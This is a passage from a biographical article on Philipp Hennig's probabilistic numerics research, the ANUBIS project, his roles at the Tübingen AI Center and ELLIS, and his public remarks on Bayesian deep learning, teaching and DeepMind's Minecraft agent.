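Hennig's second ERC project, "Advanced Numerics for Uncertainty and Bayesian Inference in Science" (ANUBIS), runs from September 2024 to August 2029. It is funded by a Consolidator Grant of about €2 million, a type of grant the ERC awards to mid-career researchers. In the first round of the 2023 call, 308 researchers received grants, according to the Swedish Research Council's *14 researchers in Sweden to receive ERC Consolidator Grant 2023* (2023). Hennig was on the reserve list and received his invitation later. The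 European Research Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2023* (2025) shows that Søren Hauberg, his co-author on the 2013 differential equation solver, also received his grant from the reserve list.

Scientists often have both measurements and physical laws, but use separate software for each. To find an unknown cause, such as a hidden source of pollution, they typically run a simulation, compare it with the data, change their guess and start again. Much of the simulation's own error goes unrecorded in this loop. According to the University of Tübingen's *ANUBIS* page, the project has three aims:

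- to put the uncertainty from measurements and from computation into one common account
- to develop a language for describing different kinds of knowledge to a computer
- to save computing time by managing the whole calculation at once

Tracking uncertainty is itself a calculation, so the University of Tübingen's *Philipp Hennig receives ERC Consolidator Grant* (2024) says the tracking has to be simpler than the calculation it accompanies. The group's recent solvers do not yet meet this condition.

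### The price of uncertainty in physical simulation

Partial differential equations describe quantities that vary in several dimensions, such as the flow of groundwater. A Gaussian process can represent the unknown solution, but it usually correlates every point with every other. *Flexible and Efficient Probabilistic PDE Solvers through Gaussian Markov Random Fields* (Weiland, Pförtner and Hennig, 2025) uses a prior in which each point depends directly only on its neighbours. The precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, then consists mostly of zeros. For a chain of 1,000 points, a full covariance matrix has a million entries, while the precision matrix has only 2,998 nonzero entries.

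New information is easy to add in this form. The posterior precision is Q + AᵀRA, where Q is the prior precision, A describes which combinations of values the equation or a sensor constrains, and R is the precision of that information. A differential equation also links only neighbouring points, so the posterior precision matrix still has few non-zero entries.

Weiland and colleagues tested the solver on 2,048 problems of flow through a porous material. It took 25.7 seconds per problem, against 8.0 seconds for the standard finite element method, and both had an average error of 0.85%, so finite elements are the better choice for anyone who needs only the solution. Computing the standard deviations took another 33.9 seconds, so the full answer with error bars took more than seven times as long as the standard one. That doesn't count the time to construct the prior, which the program does only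 once.

The choice of prior greatly affected the solver's error on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. With a general-purpose prior, the error was still 49% after the solver had imposed the equation at 100 points. With a prior that included a simplified version of the flow, the error was 2.3%.

The extra computation is easier to justify when the cause is unknown. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws*, Weiland and Hennig (2026) simulated a contaminant spreading through groundwater and tried to locate its sources from 12 noisy wells. Their method divides the area into cells and balances what flows in and out of each, so that nothing appears or vanishes by numerical error. It reconstructed the sources in 2 seconds with an error of 0.44, while a neural network took about 5 minutes and had an error of 0.76. The method also gave error bars, and when Weiland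 and Hennig added three wells, its estimates moved away from a corner where the source was in fact weak.

However, the 150-fold speed-up was measured against a neural network, not an established method for this kind of problem, so it is weak evidence of what a hydrologist would gain. When the sources were known and only the flow needed computing, a classical solver was two to three times more accurate and orders of magnitude faster. In a tsunami simulation on a grid of 31 by 31 cells, each time step took about 80 seconds, 60 of them spent computing variances. Weiland and Hennig also found that one version of the model was too confident that certain areas contained no source, and they warned against relying on its error bars in safety-critical work without independent checks.

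### Better priors and other kinds of knowledge

A single smoother prior would have fixed the problem with the integral of x², but one prior often suits one part of a function and not another. *Hierarchical Bayesian Quadrature* (Weiland, Karvonen and Hennig, 2026) deals with functions that are flat in some places and steep in others. The program divides the region into boxes, fits a separate prior to each, and combines the results in a way that restores the correlations between boxes.

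The new program splits a box only if the data justify the extra parameters. In the basic version, the logarithm of the likelihood must rise by more than 1.5 × ln N, where N is the number of evaluations, or about 7.5 for 150 evaluations. One test used an epidemic model with unknown infection and recovery rates, in which nearly all of the integral came from a narrow curved ridge. Standard Bayesian integration spread its 150 evaluations evenly, while the new program concentrated them on the ridge and was more accurate. On functions without such contrasts, the two did about equally well.

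This partly answers the old objection that users have to guess the prior, since the program now checks one of its assumptions against the computed values. But each box needs at least 5ᵈ evaluations in d dimensions, or 25 in two dimensions and 3,125 in five, so the method suits problems with few dimensions.

Moss, Astfalck, Hennig and five colleagues addressed ANUBIS's second aim in *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (2026). Exact formulas for Gaussian processes work only with certain kinds of information, such as noisy measurements. The new method gradually turns random noise into a curve, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. The image generator has to learn this process from examples, but for a Gaussian process it follows from a formula. At each step, the program draws possible finished curves, scores how well they fit the extra information, and steers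 towards the better ones.

The score can come from a nonlinear physical law or from a language model that checks whether a curve fits a written description. Generating curves took less than 5 seconds in both cases. The results can be poor if the prior makes curves that fit the description extremely unlikely.

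## The Tübingen AI Center, ELLIS and public statements on AI

Besides leading his research group, Hennig has helped build and run several AI organisations in and around Tübingen. They work closely together and have some people in common, but each has its own purpose.

### The Cluster, Cyber Valley and ELLIS

Hennig was a founding member of the University of Tübingen's Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", according to the Tübingen AI Center, and his university profile lists him on its steering committee. The cluster brings machine learning into other sciences and is one of the large, multi-year university projects that the German Research Foundation (DFG) funds as Clusters of Excellence.

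Cyber Valley connects AI researchers in the state of Baden-Württemberg with start-ups and industry. It dates from 2016, according to India Education Diary's *University Of Tübingen Establishes National AI Center With A Symposium*. Cyber Valley's website lists Hennig as deputy spokesperson but doesn't give dates for the role.

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a Europe-wide network of machine learning researchers. Hennig is a founding Fellow. Together with Lorenzo Rosasco and Francis Bach, two specialists in the theory of machine learning, he directs the network's research programme on the theory and algorithms behind modern learning systems.

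The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a separate organisation. It was the first ELLIS institute and was still being set up in 2023 with money from the Hector Foundation. It lists Hennig only as a former affiliated researcher, so his current ELLIS roles are in the network.

### The Tübingen AI Center

The University of Tübingen hosts the Tübingen AI Center in cooperation with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The centre is one of five university-based or regional AI centres that the federal research ministry supports. Its researchers want to build learning systems that need less data, cope better with unexpected conditions and make fairer decisions that are easier to interpret. It also has a fund to help researchers and students start socially useful projects. Early recipients included a team developing small robots for regenerative farming and an initiative that brings AI into schools.

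The federal and state governments have given the Center €20 million a year since 1 July 2022, according to India Education Diary. At a symposium in July 2023 the Center celebrated its "permanent establishment", but Winfried Kretschmann, then state premier, spoke of funding until 2028. He mentioned €10 million, which is consistent with the €20 million total if each government pays half.

In a 2024 paper, Hennig acknowledged funding from the DFG through the Cluster, from the federal ministry through the Center, and from the state's science ministry.

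Hennig now directs the Tübingen AI Center with Matthias Bethge. Bernhard Schölkopf, whose department Hennig joined as a postdoc in 2011, is co-director. Hennig's university profile gives his start date as July 2025, but the Center's announcement is dated 9 July 2026. In the announcement, he speaks of taking on the responsibility "at this point in time", which suggests a new appointment. The profile may be wrong by a year, or the Center may have announced the appointment late.

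The directors set the Center's scientific strategy and encourage work across disciplines. Bethge said in 2023 that the new funding would allow the Center to double its founding team of professors, Max Planck directors and group leaders within a few years. In July 2026 the university appointed Veronika Eyring as professor of AI for climate and physical systems, according to the University of Tübingen's *First director of new AI Research School appointed* (2026). She works partly at the Center and partly at a new research school in Heilbronn.

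### The 2023 interview

In August 2023 Hennig was a guest on the podcast "Learning Bayesian Statistics" (transcript in Metacast, *#88 Bridging Computation & Inference in Artificial Intelligent Systems, with Philipp Hennig*, 2023). His main criticism of AI was that the algorithms for training neural networks lag far behind the networks themselves. He argued that even the people who train the largest networks understand very little about how and why training proceeds as it does, or whether it wastes computation. He attributed this to a lack of mathematical tools rather than a lack of interest.

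Part of the problem, he said, is that the field inherited its numerical methods from people who were solving more precise problems. BFGS works well with exact gradients, but the noise in a stochastic gradient can be larger than the signal. If the true slope is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of samples have the wrong sign. BFGS isn't stable under such noise, so researchers went back to the simpler stochastic gradient descent. As a result, even the richest companies spend a lot of time tuning learning rates.

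Hennig used the COVID-19 pandemic to explain what he would do differently. A standard model of an epidemic divides the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. The infectious share, I, changes at the rate βSI − γI, where S is the susceptible share, β depends on how often people meet and γ is the recovery rate. If S is 0.9, β is 0.3 per day and γ is 0.1 per day, infections grow by about 17% a day. If a lockdown halves β, growth falls to 3.5% a day.

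Nobody observes β directly, and it changes as people change their behaviour. A curve fitted only to past case numbers extrapolates badly because it is not based on how infections spread, while a solver given only the equation produces a curve that may not match the cases. Hennig would use the filter from his 2021 paper with Schmidt and Krämer, which combines the equation and the case numbers in one pass through time, instead of rerunning the solver with different guesses for β. A second pass, backwards, makes the estimates consistent.

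Hennig acknowledged that users dislike methods that take more computation, and he compared the situation to a market in which new algorithms have to offer more without being slower to run. The ProbNum library was designed for flexibility rather than speed. One of his doctoral students, Nicholas Krämer, had written faster differential equation solvers, which Hennig said usually beat those in SciPy and came close to the fastest conventional ones in the same programming framework. But he said the field lacked people who could write fast, robust software.

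With unlimited resources, Hennig would create a new way of programming in which any variable could be random. Users could supply data, equations or symmetries, and the computer would work out how to combine them. He thought this was too much for "a dozen PhD students" and needed a large organisation. ANUBIS, which began a year later, includes a related but narrower goal, a language for describing different kinds of knowledge.

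When asked which great scientist he would like to have dinner with, Hennig chose his doctoral supervisor, David MacKay, who died in 2016. He recalled that MacKay was quick to call out salesmanship, buzzwords and profit-driven research, and said he was sure MacKay would have found much to criticise in the recent development of machine learning.

### The case for Bayesian deep learning

Hennig and 24 co-authors argued in a 2024 position paper (Papamarkou, Skoularidou et al.) that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights for a neural network, whereas Bayesian deep learning computes a posterior distribution over many possible sets and averages their predictions.

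Suppose that two sets of weights fit the training data equally well, but one gives a new answer a 95% chance of being right and the other gives it 15%. Ordinary training might find only the first set, and the user would then see 95%. Averaging the two gives 55%, from which the user can tell that the data are not enough to decide whether the answer is right. A hospital could then pass the case to a doctor, or a laboratory could collect more data before deciding.

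The paper illustrates overconfidence with a test from January 2024. Papamarkou and colleagues gave two chatbots the formula of sulfuric acid in a standard text notation and asked whether its name was "osmium tetroxide". Both said yes, with Bing Chat claiming 100% confidence and Llama 2 claiming 90%. This shows that two chatbots were badly wrong about one question, but it doesn't test whether a Bayesian version would have done better.

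Besides improving error estimates, this approach can use a prior to bring existing knowledge into a model when data are scarce. The posterior can then serve as the prior for the next batch of data, so the model can adapt without forgetting what it learned before. The uncertainty can also show which new examples would be most useful to label.

The main objection, which Papamarkou and colleagues took seriously, is the extra computation. If error bars require much more of it, a company may do better to use it to improve the model's predictions. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different starting points and compare their answers, but five networks need about five times the computation of one. Running them in parallel saves time but not hardware, and even leading companies struggle to get enough chips to train a single large model.

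They replied that Bayesian methods need not require so much computation. After training, the Laplace approximation adds only as much computation as a few epochs, or passes through the training data. Another method, SWAG, builds a posterior from weights that training produces anyway. Bayesian inference can also cover only part of a network, such as its last layer or the small set of extra weights used in fine-tuning. Probabilistic numerics could help by choosing the most informative data, which matters because loading data now often limits the speed of training. Hennig had made the same point in the podcast.

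This reply is more convincing for fine-tuning than for training a large language model from scratch. If training passes through the data only about once, a few more passes could take more computation than the training itself. SWAG also shares a weakness with the Laplace approximation, which is that it covers only one solution. Papamarkou and colleagues conceded that nobody had yet combined speed, low memory use, accurate predictions and reliable uncertainty.

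In November 2024, Hennig attended a week-long seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, where the debate continued. In *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, Fortuin, Khan and colleagues acknowledged that Bayesian deep learning often has less practical impact than it promises. Laurence Aitchison, who had also signed the position paper, questioned whether the initial training of large models needs Bayesian methods. He argued that if a model sees each example only once, overfitting is not a concern and the standard objective is already equivalent to Bayesian averaging. He saw more use for Bayesian methods in fine-tuning.

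Participants also debated whether Bayesian methods are useless if they cannot scale to large language models. Those who disagreed pointed to scientific experiments and other problems with little data. Hennig's work in ANUBIS addresses such problems, so its value does not depend on whether Bayesian language models succeed.

### Teaching as a scholar's legacy

In his own talk at Dagstuhl, Hennig called teaching the principal way for academics to create value. He argued that companies compete with universities in research, but only universities teach. Lecturers decide "what to let die" by leaving a subject out of their courses. He therefore thought that academics who want their work to outlast them should try to get it into the curriculum, and that writing papers is not the best way to do this.

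He said that several valuable ideas had already disappeared from most courses, including message passing in graphical models, the basis of his doctoral thesis. He proposed that universities teach machine learning differently from one another, so that students collectively retain more knowledge. The argument is plausible, though Hennig has an obvious interest in it as the co-author of a textbook on a small field. He has also put effort into his own teaching, and Tübingen's student union has twice given him its annual teaching award.

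### Minecraft and the directorship

The Science Media Center, a German service that provides journalists with expert comments, lists two statements by Hennig. One is about reducing hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as facts. The other is about an AI that plays Minecraft.

The Minecraft system, Google DeepMind's Dreamer, made news in April 2025, as Semafor's *Google AI masters Minecraft* (2025) reported. It learned to collect diamonds by trial and error, without examples from human players. One neural network predicts the outcome of each possible action, a second rates that outcome, and a third selects the action. According to heise online's *Study*, the researchers helped the system by setting a minimum number of hits for each attempt to mine a block, which players normally have to hit repeatedly.

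In comments quoted by Galaxus, Hennig said Minecraft is hard for AI because each world is different, so a program cannot memorise a sequence of moves, and because collecting a diamond takes a long plan that is rewarded only at the end. DeepMind had submitted the paper in January 2023. Hennig said that researchers saw the result as a great success at the time, but that Dreamer's abilities had since become "somewhat less impressive" because AI had advanced so much.

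Other experts commented more on the method than on the achievement. Georg Martius of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems called the study groundbreaking, partly because Dreamer used the same settings for many different tasks. Jan Peters of TU Darmstadt found Dreamer's rules of thumb "intellectually unsatisfactory" and doubted that they would be of much use outside simulations.

Hennig made his broadest comment on AI and society as the new director of the Tübingen AI Center. He said that AI plays "a central, but not always a positive role" in almost all of the most important challenges of the time, and that Europe is "on the backfoot". He did not specify which effects he considered harmful. He said he planned to work with colleagues and students to give Tübingen's basic research more impact on science, society and the economy. He took no position on catastrophic risk from AI,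 AI regulation or a slowdown in AI development in this statement, the interview, the position paper or his quoted comments on Minecraft.
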